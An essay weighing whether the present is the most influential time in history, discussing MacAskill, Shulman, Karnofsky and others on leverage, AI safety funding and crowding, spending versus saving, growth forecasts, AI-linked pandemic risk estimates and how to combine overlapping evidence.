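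Leverage also depends on how many people share the influence. MacAskill suggests that the twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth. If the twentieth century mattered three times as much, and everyone alive in a century had an equal share of its influence, each person in the seventeenth century would have had about 1.7 times as much influence as each person in the twentieth.

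In the comments on the post, MacAskill lists what raises and lowers leverage. It rises with the chance to influence pivotal moments, with how pivotal they are, and with how well people understand what would help. It falls with population, with how much others already spend on influencing the long run, and with the chance that lock-in or extinction has already settled the matter. If people have no idea what would help, leverage is zero even in a tiny population, which suggests multiplying the factors:

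leverage = stakes × power to affect them × understanding of what helps / crowding

Leverage is roughly the stakes multiplied by people's understanding of what helps, divided by crowding, which covers both population and competing money. Higher stakes can therefore add little leverage. If AI makes the stakes ten times as high, halves people's understanding and quadruples crowding, leverage becomes 10 × 0.5 / 4, or only 1.25 times what it was.

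### Fast change and concentrated decisions

Fast technological change makes a critical invention more likely, but it also makes planning harder. MacAskill points out that people who care about the distant future have an advantage in a stable world. Most others care mainly about their own lifetimes and neglect projects that take a long time to produce benefits, so a patient donor can easily find good ones to fund. When technology changes fast, nobody can make reliable long-term plans, and this advantage disappears. For example, someone who endows a school for AI regulators in 2026 can't know whether people will still be regulating AI in 2046.

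Poor understanding can also make influence harmful. A campaign that slows down one AI company might let a more reckless rival take the lead. If people in an era can easily influence events but can't tell which changes would be better, they have little leverage in MacAskill's sense.

Even people who know what would help may be unable to make it happen, because a few companies and governments decide when to train a powerful model, who can test it and when to release it. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The prize may encourage inspections, but they can't happen unless the companies agree to them.

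Influence can also be easier when few people make the decisions, because a good safety test or a well-timed argument has to convince only those few. Company researchers, senior officials and the people they listen to may therefore have a lot of leverage, and everyone else very little. An average for the whole era would hide this difference, but MacAskill's definition can apply to a particular person at a particular time.

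### How crowded is AI safety?

Early money usually does more good than late money, because the first donors can take the best opportunities. Shulman's example is smallpox eradication, which had an extraordinarily high return compared with work in today's more crowded field of global health. He also thinks that founding a field, such as AI safety or population ethics, does much more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. So he found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than 2019 for an extra altruist to work directly on reducing long-run risks. He expected leverage to keep falling as more people came to care about the distant future.

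The field has grown quickly since then. AI safety organisations had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Funding is growing faster. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. The funders in Manifund's table total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough, because some money is counted twice and two funders have no figure for 2025.

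If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. The good done by one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so tripling the total cuts it to a third. A dollar given to AI safety in 2026 would then have about a third of the leverage of a dollar given in 2025, unless the stakes have risen or the opportunities have improved enough to make up for it.

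Crowding doesn't always reduce leverage. MacAskill replied to Shulman that most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale, so the first money may achieve little until a field is large enough to function. Some areas of AI safety are also much more crowded than others. Of 2,328 papers on AI safety at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only nine were about control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad, and two were about the welfare of AI systems. Conference papers are an incomplete measure of research, but these figures suggest that people can still found new fields within AI safety.

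The whole effort is also small, since eleven hundred people are about one in seven million of the world's population. In the exchange with Shulman, MacAskill accepted that "very low but not nonexistent" concern for the long-run future is a pretty good reason to think the present is unusually influential, and that he had left it off his list. The small size of today's civilisation also raises each person's leverage, but that advantage could last for centuries, while the neglect of AI safety may be ending now.

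Much more money may be on its way. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. TNW, a technology news site, describes an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Much of it may go to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare, but a twentieth of that $37 billion would match what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. None of this is guaranteed, and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own filing calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable.

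This money depends on AI's success. TNW observes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the stock-market value of AI companies. Funders also respond directly to the evidence. Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving, attributed its faster spending to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon. So the same progress that makes the era look eventful also brings more money into the field, which lowers the leverage of each additional dollar.

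### The argument that later people will know more

MacAskill's second main argument against the hinge hypothesis, after the one from low priors, is inductive. People's leverage has grown as they have learned more. Knowledge will probably keep growing, so later people will probably have more leverage than we do.

MacAskill thinks it is fairly clear that people in 1600 had less leverage than people today. Their science and morals were mistaken, and they neither knew about nor could have prevented risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. He allows one possible exception, that they could shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions.

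The comparisons with 1920 and 1970 are closer, because people could already have foreseen some dangers from new technology. But MacAskill thinks they could have done little about AI or synthetic biology. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and their consensus that humans were changing the climate formed between the 1970s and 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that, without this field, a donor would have reliably chosen to work on extinction risk.

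Later generations may see our own ignorance as just as serious. MacAskill's examples include how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Suppose we have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, and people in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. We should therefore pass it on unless the losses from doing so exceed 0.2.

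Shulman disputed the history. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and other pioneers discussed the possibility of human-level AI and global disaster from the start of the field, and people worried about engineered plagues early in the twentieth century. Shulman thinks a movement looking for threats to humanity's future at the time would have found both and could have made progress on them. MacAskill conceded that his original claim was too strong and "probably just wrong", but he wasn't sure he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. In the late 1980s, one group of idealistic futurists focused on nanotechnology, which turned out to matter less.

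Smallpox eradication shows the same difficulty. MacAskill agrees that it was enormously cost-effective, but doubts that a donor in the 1970s could have known this in advance, given the long record of failed aid projects. Shulman is right that the best early opportunities were excellent, but a donor who couldn't recognise them would have had to spread the money over many projects, most of them much worse. We therefore can't tell from the known successes how much leverage such a donor had.

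The inductive argument also depends on later people still having something to influence. After a lock-in, knowledge could keep growing without giving anyone more leverage. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and notes that each generation has less future ahead of it to affect, so at some point the loss from waiting will exceed the gain. We can't tell from the past trend whether AI is about to bring that point forward.

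### Mogensen's replies

Mogensen sees a problem with MacAskill's use of expected value to define leverage. Expected value depends on somebody's beliefs, and MacAskill says to use our own. But we know which actions in 1600 would have helped. Judged by our beliefs, people then could have done a lot of good in expectation, even though they didn't know it. Their moral mistakes don't reduce their leverage either, since MacAskill defines it by how much good people *can* do, whether or not they choose to do it.

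Mogensen's repair is to imagine that people in 1600 had tried to do as much good as possible. We use their scientific and moral beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, then use our own to judge how much good that choice would have done. This fits MacAskill's argument well, because under this repair past ignorance lowers leverage by leading people to choose badly.

The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts using one's time to increase the number of altruists as investing, but it is unclear whether using money for the same purpose also counts, or whether making existing altruists more powerful does. His remark about religion suggests that changing people's values counts as spending. The natural way to settle such cases would be to call anything done for the sake of the distant future an investment, but longtermists do almost everything for that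 reason. They would almost always be investing, and opportunities to help the long run could not add to a time's leverage.

Much AI safety funding is hard to classify as either spending or investing. According to Manifund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Such a grant looks like spending if the recipients do useful research within a year, but like investing if they mostly recruit and train others. How these grants are classified could change the estimate of how much leverage people have now a good deal.

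Mogensen also argues that MacAskill compares the wrong quantities. A donor today has to choose between spending and investing, so the relevant quantity is the difference in how much good each would do. Suppose a unit of money could do 1 unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and can do 100 units today either way. The value of spending has risen a hundredfold, but a donor today has no reason to prefer investing. This is a strong objection to the advice to save, but a weaker defence of the hinge hypothesis, which compares how much good direct spending can do at different times. If that value is rising, the rise is still evidence that the hinge lies ahead.

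### When there is little time left to wait

Short AI timelines can change the decision even if they don't make the present the most influential time ever. If transformative AI is only a few years away, there may be no later time to which a donor can safely pass money. The case for waiting rests on centuries of growth, and a few years of growth add very little. The return from waiting T years, compared with spending now, is:

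value of waiting = (1 + r)^T × (1 − q)^T × leverage later / leverage now

Here r is the yearly return on investments, and q is the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, for instance through extinction, a lock-in or government confiscation. The table assumes a 5% return and equal leverage now and later.

| Years waited | No risk | 5% risk a year | 10% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
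| 20 | 2.65 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 200 | about 17,000 | 0.61 | about 0.00001 |

If saving carried no risk, the present would need 17,000 times as much leverage as a time two centuries away to justify spending now, but only 1.28 times as much as a time five years away. A risk of just under 5% a year cancels the return. If transformative AI arrives in five years and has an even chance of making all savings useless, each dollar saved until afterwards is worth an expected 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 dollars. A donor should then spend now even if the present has only two-thirds of the leverage of the time after AI.

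Returns could be much higher than 5% during an AI boom. The Anthropic founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, according to Sataua, so it gained about 40% by the time the company went public. But a donor who holds AI shares will tend to be rich when other safety donors are too. Shulman suggests a better reason to save: to insure the field against losing a major funder. Savings do this best if they keep their value when AI shares fall.

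Donors could also wait just a year or two, rather than until after transformative AI, and still learn a lot about which work is useful. If their chance of choosing well rises from 60% to 80% in two years, their money will do about a third more good, and investment growth will bring the total gain to 47%. But if total spending on AI safety doubles in the meantime and returns are logarithmic, then even with these gains the money will do only about 0.7 times as much good as it would now. The case for spending now therefore depends partly on other donors giving more later.

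### The restricted claim

For practical purposes, MacAskill's restricted claim, about the next thousand years, matters more than his claim about all of history. In the restricted claim, he compares us only with the billions or hundreds of billions of people who will live during that period, because they are the ones we might pass resources to. One reader thought even a thousand years was optimistic, because they knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries. MacAskill warns against being certain that money can't last more than a thousand years. Even a small chance that it does could have great expected value, because by then it might have grown to a large share of the world's wealth.

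The restricted claim also starts with a much higher probability. If each of the next ten centuries were equally likely to be the most influential of the ten, ours would have a 1 in 10 chance, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise that to 1 in 2. MacAskill still considers the claim hard to defend, because fast growth and life on a single planet distinguish the coming millennium from later ones but not our century from the next.

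Short AI timelines could supply what is missing, because they do distinguish people alive in 2026 from people alive in 2226. They support the restricted claim if people can affect how AI arrives and if leverage falls afterwards. If AI does not settle the long-run future, people in 2226 may have more leverage than we do, because they will have two more centuries of knowledge.

People today could also have more leverage than anyone later simply because nobody will be able to affect the long run after AI arrives. The restricted claim would then be true even if people have only a little leverage today, and saving for the distant future would be pointless. But so little leverage might not justify working on the long run at all, and a donor might do more good by funding malaria treatment.

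### An example in numbers

Suppose we give a 20% chance to our era being eventful, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then see evidence of AI progress that multiplies those odds by 10. The new odds are 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. Suppose also that people have high leverage in 20% of eventful eras and 10% of quiet ones, where planning is easier and fewer people compete to shape the future. If the evidence bears on leverage only through eventfulness, the probability of high leverage changes as follows:

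before: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 12%

after: 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 17%

The odds of high leverage rise by a factor of only 1.5, and would rise by a factor of 1.8 even if we were certain that the era is eventful. Both figures depend on how much more likely high leverage is in an eventful era than in a quiet one.

| High leverage in an eventful era | High leverage in a quiet era | Factor for the odds of an eventful era | Factor for the odds of high leverage |
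|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 10 | 0.7 |

In the last row, evidence of an eventful era makes high leverage less likely. That could happen if events moved too fast for anyone to understand them, or if a few people made every important decision.

Crowding can have the same effect. In the earlier case, people have high leverage in 20% of eventful eras. If striking AI progress attracts so much money and talent that this figure falls to 12% when it occurs, the probability of high leverage after seeing the evidence is 0.71 × 0.12 + 0.29 × 0.1, or 11%, slightly lower than before seeing it.

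## Are AI, biotechnology and growth separate evidence?

People who think we live at a pivotal time seldom rely on AI alone. They also cite the danger of engineered pandemics and an economy that grows much faster than it did for most of history. Any era of fast technological progress would probably show all three signs, whether or not it was pivotal. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were separate evidence would therefore turn three modest ratios into a large one by counting the same progress three times.

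### When may we multiply likelihood ratios?

We can multiply the likelihood ratios for two signs only if the signs are conditionally independent, and they aren't if they share a cause. Even if we don't live at a pivotal time, striking AI progress suggests that technology is moving fast, which makes dangerous biotechnology and fast growth more likely too.

Suppose, for illustration, that technology moves fast with probability 0.9 if the hinge is now and 0.09 if it is not. Each of the three signs has a probability of 0.9 in a fast era and 0.05 in a slow one. Suppose also that the signs have no other connection with the hinge or with each other. The probability of seeing one particular sign is then:

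if the hinge is now: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815

if it is not: 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.1265

The ratio for one sign is 0.815/0.1265, or about 6.4. For all three signs together, the probabilities are:

if the hinge is now: 0.9 × 0.9³ + 0.1 × 0.05³ = 0.656

if it is not: 0.09 × 0.9³ + 0.91 × 0.05³ = 0.0657

| Signs seen | Ratio from multiplying | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.4 | 6.4 |
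| Two | 42 | 9.7 |
| Three | 267 | 10.0 |

With a 1% prior that the hinge is now, multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios gives a posterior of 73%, but the correct figure is 9%. The later signs add little because the first one already makes a fast era likely. Even if the hinge is not now, one sign raises the probability of a fast era from 9% to 64%, and two raise it to 97%. However many signs we add, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed the ratio for fast technology itself, which is 0.9/0.09, or 10.

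### What does AI add if the era is already fast?

We know without looking at AI that technology has moved fast for the past two centuries. The further evidence from AI therefore depends on how much more likely AI progress is in a fast era that contains the hinge than in a fast era that doesn't. In the illustration, AI progress is equally likely in both, so it adds no evidence once we know that the era is fast. If its probability were instead 0.9 in a fast era with the hinge and 0.45 in a fast era without it, AI would contribute a further factor of 2, bringing the joint ratio for the three signs to about 20.

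This matters for anyone who starts from MacAskill's 2019 range of 0.1% to 1%, which already takes fast growth into account. The earlier ratio of 14 doesn't suit that starting point, because most of the seven pivotal-seeming centuries it is based on had slow growth. World growth first exceeded 3% a year shortly after 1900, according to the data in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The twentieth century is therefore the only complete century of such growth, and with two world wars it surely seemed pivotal.

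One false alarm in one century gives a rate of 2/3 by Laplace's rule, and a ratio of at most 1.5. If we count only machines starting to take over research, the twentieth century had no false alarm, so the rate is 1/3 and the ratio is at most 3. The 1% then rises to at most 1.5% or 2.9%, respectively. A single century can hardly settle the rate, and someone with good reasons to think that fast eras rarely produce such AI could defend a higher ratio, but those reasons would have to come from outside the historical record.

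### Why would a fast-growing era be influential?

MacAskill's argument that fast growth must be brief, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson, doesn't depend on AI, or even on computers. Karnofsky estimates that the current growth rate can last at most about another 8,000 years.

The argument from fast growth overlaps with the argument from AI. Fast growth is supposed to bring influence by making critical inventions more likely, and MacAskill's examples of such inventions are artificial intelligence and particularly dangerous weapons. So fast growth is evidence that we live at a pivotal time partly because it makes the arrival of AI more likely. Once we have direct evidence that AI is arriving, that part of the growth argument adds little.

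The only remaining evidence from fast growth is the chance that it will also produce some other critical technology, perhaps one that nobody has thought of. This adds to the evidence from AI, but it applies to every century in which growth stays fast.

### Does the growth record point to an explosion?

A bolder argument is that growth, besides being fast, has sped up throughout history and will soon do so again. In a 2000 paper, Hanson described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods of steady growth separated by jumps to a much faster rate. Farming brought one such jump and industry another. This pattern was visible well before modern AI, so it is separate evidence that another jump is possible. But two jumps are too few to predict when the next will come.

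Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a smooth curve instead. The data run from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people produced perhaps $400 each per year, to 2019. In Roodman's model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate ∝ output^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is more than zero, each doubling tends to come sooner than the last, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman added random shocks, to represent events such as the Black Death, and found a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Nobody expects infinite output, so a more useful figure is the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. Davidson reports that the model's median for this is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. (Karnofsky's summary of the forecast as "2043-2065" matches the median and the late end of that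 range.)

Growth accelerates because everyone can use an idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

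This kind of extrapolation has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since halved. Roodman's own model would also have greatly underestimated nineteenth-century growth from earlier data, and it overestimates growth since 1990. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median date of 2047, but contrasts it with a reasonable expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

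### Which growth forecasts already assume AI?

Roodman put no data about AI into the model, but Davidson explains why its date is still not independent support for short AI timelines. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880 this loop broke in the richer countries, where people began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. Since then income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year, and if anything growth has recently slowed. Models like Roodman's assume that the loop still works, so Davidson trusts their forecasts only if something restores it. Advanced AI could do that, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible channel for a growth explosion.

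The long-run record is therefore better evidence about what AI would do than about when it will arrive. For someone who already expects AI to replace human researchers, the record is a reasonable basis for expecting very fast growth afterwards. But AI's arrival and the resulting growth would be one transition, so counting them as two signs that our time is pivotal would be a mistake.

Davidson's headline estimate makes the overlap easy to see. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), "explosive" means that the world economy grows by 30% a year and so doubles every two to three years. Davidson gives this at least a 10% chance of happening this century, roughly as follows:

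more than 30% (human-level AI arrives in time) × more than 1/3 (it then causes explosive growth) = at least 10%

Only the one-third comes from the study of growth. If new AI results raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of explosive growth would rise to at least 30%, but counting that increase as separate evidence would count the AI results twice. Cotra's early forecasts overlap with growth forecasts even more closely, because they *defined* transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year.

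| Growth evidence | Does it assume advanced AI? | What it adds once we know about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth can't last | No | Other critical technologies may appear in the same period |
| Hanson's growth modes | No | Growth has jumped before |
| Roodman's curve | Not in the data, but AI is the likeliest way to restore the feedback loop | Some reason to expect AI to have very large effects |
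| Davidson's 10% | Yes | Only the one-third chance that human-level AI causes explosive growth |

### Steady growth and the economists' forecasts

Economists mostly do not expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms the best software engineers and can run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all physical tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. To explain their modest forecasts, they cited the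 decades that factories took to benefit from electricity, shortages of power and chips, and ageing populations.

The rapid scenario assumes advanced AI, so its growth forecast, like Davidson's, is not independent of AI. But it supports the opposite conclusion, because economists who imagined very capable AI still expected growth at a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s.

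Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, doubts that the respondents had fully imagined the scenario and believes few had thought much about how AI affects growth. He gives more weight to trends in AI benchmarks and revenue. That seems right for predicting how soon capable AI will arrive, but those trends can't show how an economy behaves once it has such AI, which nobody has directly observed. The economists also expected more disruption than their growth forecast alone suggests. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. One reader of Schubert's post pointed out that this share has stayed between about 58% and 67% since records began in the 1940s.

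We should also count steady growth as evidence against a fast era. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that the lack of acceleration in rich countries made him especially sceptical of transformative AI before 2036. Suppose that the third sign in the first illustration is accelerating growth, and that we see the other two signs without it. The joint ratio is then 7.7, compared with 9.7 if we hadn't looked at growth. The drop is small because the other two signs already make a fast era very likely, which is also why seeing a third sign would add little.

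### Does pandemic risk depend on AI?

The evidence from biotechnology is partly separate from the evidence from AI, because much of the concern about engineered pandemics would remain even if AI progress had stalled in 2015. That concern is much older than modern AI, and the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* cites synthetic biology as a reason to expect a time of perils without linking it to AI.

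AI and biotechnology have since become harder to separate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI as rapidly advancing biotechnology by speeding up discovery, design and experiments. If that is right, AI causes some of the progress in biotechnology, and the two also share a cause.

The best measure of how much the danger depends on AI comes from a 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how these estimates would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

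| Condition | Experts' median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do certain dangerous laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

If AI matches the virologists, four-fifths of the estimated risk is due to AI. Over ten years at a constant rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline. Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. So for these experts, most of the new evidence about pandemic risk is evidence about AI.

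A later experiment weakened the link somewhat. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed all three main tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The 77 forecasters in the study had expected 27% and 12% respectively. When they learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. A strong score on a written test was evidently a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory in mid-2025, though today's models are much more capable than those in the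 trial.

All these estimates are for a disaster far smaller than the time-of-perils view requires. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, and humanity has survived much worse. A fivefold increase in that risk might not mean a fivefold increase in the risk of extinction. The effect of the safeguards is better evidence for the hinge hypothesis, because it suggests that people today can reduce the danger, which evidence of AI progress alone doesn't show.

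Pandemics and AI lock-in are also different reasons why the hinge might be now, so each adds to its probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hinge is now because of AI and a 1% chance that it is now because of pandemics. If these don't overlap, the total is 6%. Evidence that doubles the pandemic part and leaves the AI part unchanged brings the total to 7%, which raises the odds of a present hinge by a factor of only about 1.2. So even if the evidence about pandemics is strong and independent, we can't simply multiply its ratio by the ratio from AI.

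### MacAskill's five general arguments

The 2019 post lists five arguments for a present hinge that don't depend on the details of any technology:

- We live early in history, and earlier generations can influence the values of later ones.
- Growth is unusually fast.
- The long-run trend suggests that growth will soon reach its fastest ever rate and then slow down.
- On a single planet, people can easily communicate and cooperate.
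- On a single planet, humanity is more likely to become extinct.

MacAskill thinks the five considerations together should substantially raise the probability that the present is a hinge of history, though not to a high level. But they are not all independent. The last two follow from the same fact, and fast growth and life on a single planet are both partly signs that we are early in history.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent can greatly overstate the chance that our century is the hinge. Suppose that civilisation lasts a million centuries, that people spend the first 2,100 of them on one planet, that growth is fast in ten of those 2,100, and that the hinge must fall in one of the ten. Fast growth then has a likelihood ratio of about 111,000, and living on one planet has a ratio of about 476. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives our century a 98% chance of being the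 hinge. The correct chance is one in ten, because every century of fast growth is also one in which people live on one planet, so the second fact adds no evidence once we know the first.

The arguments also overlap with AI. The forecast of a peak in growth is the one Davidson found to depend on advanced AI. The argument from extinction depends on which disasters could destroy one planet but not several. Asteroids could, but MacAskill puts the yearly chance of a major collision at about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across. Ord estimates that misaligned superintelligence is the larger danger, and MacAskill points out that settling a second planet would give little protection against it. So living on a single planet adds only a little to the extinction risk that people already attribute to AI.

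Easy communication and the small size of today's economy are more separate from the AI evidence, because they would give people unusual influence even without AI. But unless AI speeds up the settlement of space, both conditions will probably last for centuries, so they don't single out the present. If AI does speed it up, living on a single planet becomes a sign of the present in particular, but that inference depends on the AI forecast.

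### Is varied evidence always stronger?

Most people naturally trust a conclusion more when different kinds of evidence support it. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) call this the variety-of-evidence thesis in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*. On one plausible reading, positive results from several independent instruments confirm a claim more than the same number of positive results from one instrument. But they showed that the thesis can fail when we aren't sure that the instruments work.

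Two yeses from one source can support a claim more strongly than one yes from each of two separate sources. Suppose that any source has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. An unreliable source answers at random and says yes one time in five. Two yeses from one source have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032, if it is false, which is a ratio of 7.25. With two separate sources, each yes has a ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, and together they have a ratio of about 5.1. The single source gives stronger evidence because an unreliable source would seldom say yes twice, so the second yes makes it more likely that the source is reliable.

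The philosopher François Claveau replied that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), he showed that the thesis holds again if each unreliable source is consistently biased in one direction. Suppose one in five unreliable sources always reports yes and the rest always report no. A second yes from the same source then adds nothing, because a source biased toward yes would have repeated it anyway.

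| How unreliable sources behave | Two yeses from one source | Two yeses from separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| They answer at random | 7.25 | 5.1 |
| They are consistently biased | 2.25 | 5.1 |

Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, making them more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence. Philosophers still dispute how to measure partial independence. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes conclude that the value of agreement between sources depends on how one models unreliability.

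For the hinge hypothesis, consistent bias is the more realistic worry. People who are inclined to think their own time is special will tend to conclude that it is, whether they study AI, biotechnology or economic growth. Much of the work on AI timelines and growth also comes from one group. Roodman, Davidson, Cotra, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky all did the work described here at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's report, Cotra guided it, and Roodman and Shulman reviewed drafts. Karnofsky notes that most of the analyses he cites came from Open Philanthropy, which he was then helping to run.

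Their conclusions could still be right, and Davidson also sought reviews from academic economists. But if the members of this circle share a bias, their agreement about AI and growth is closer to one piece of evidence than two. The economists in the 2026 survey are a more independent check on what AI would do to growth, and most of them don't expect explosive growth.

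## How likely is a present hinge under different AI forecasts?

Because the evidence overlaps so much, a calculation of the probability that the hinge is now has to count AI progress only once. MacAskill starts from a prior and multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio. Another method, which Karnofsky partly carried out in 2021, multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead from AI to leverage. The two methods can give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds, mainly because they start from different knowledge about our place in history.

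### The published estimates

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%. He had the impression that many people who share his concern for the long-run future would say more than 30%. In the later chapter, he guesses that Parfit would have accepted that we are among the most influential people ever if civilisation survives the next few centuries. Parfit would then have given the hinge hypothesis more than 10%, unless he thought survival extremely unlikely. Ord started from a prior of 2.5% or 5% and thought the available evidence could easily raise it above 10%.

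Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another". In the weaker sense, humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. In the stronger sense, whatever replaces them can also create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. His separate estimates give:

weaker sense: 2/3 (transformative AI by 2100) × 1/2 = 33%

stronger sense: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 17%

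These are close to the two ends of his range. Both factors are minimums, so the products are on the low side of what he believed. He accepted that his range was about 100 times higher than his prior of 1 in 1,000, which left him with a burden of proof. Moving from that prior to 15% required a likelihood ratio of about 180, and moving to 30% required about 430.

| Who | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
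| MacAskill, 2019 | This is the most influential century ever | 0.1% to 1% |
| Many longtermists, in MacAskill's impression | The same | More than 30% |
| Parfit, as MacAskill reconstructs his view | We are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number | More than 10% |
| Ord, 2019 | A first pivotal event, such as extinction or lock-in, comes in the next century | More than 10% |
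| Karnofsky, 2021 | This is the most important century, in one of two senses | 15% to 30% |

Karnofsky and MacAskill disagree less than they appear to, because Karnofsky's claim doesn't require anyone to have leverage. Someone could accept both Karnofsky's 17% and MacAskill's 1% by thinking that, if such a transition comes, there is only about a 6% chance that people today have more leverage than anyone else. They also differ less in practice, since MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even at 0.1%, it might be right to spend heavily on whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true.

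MacAskill has since moved towards the higher estimates, but he doesn't seem to have published a new number. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an informal test he had been running since 2017. He compared people who expect broad trends to continue, and so doubt that any particular time is special, with people who reason from the details of how something works. The second group did better on the spread of the coronavirus, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI, though he regretted not having kept a formal record. All four predictions were about how something measurable would change over a few years, so the second group's success is a reason to trust its forecasts of when AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence that the group is right about lock-in or leverage, which nobody has been able to test.

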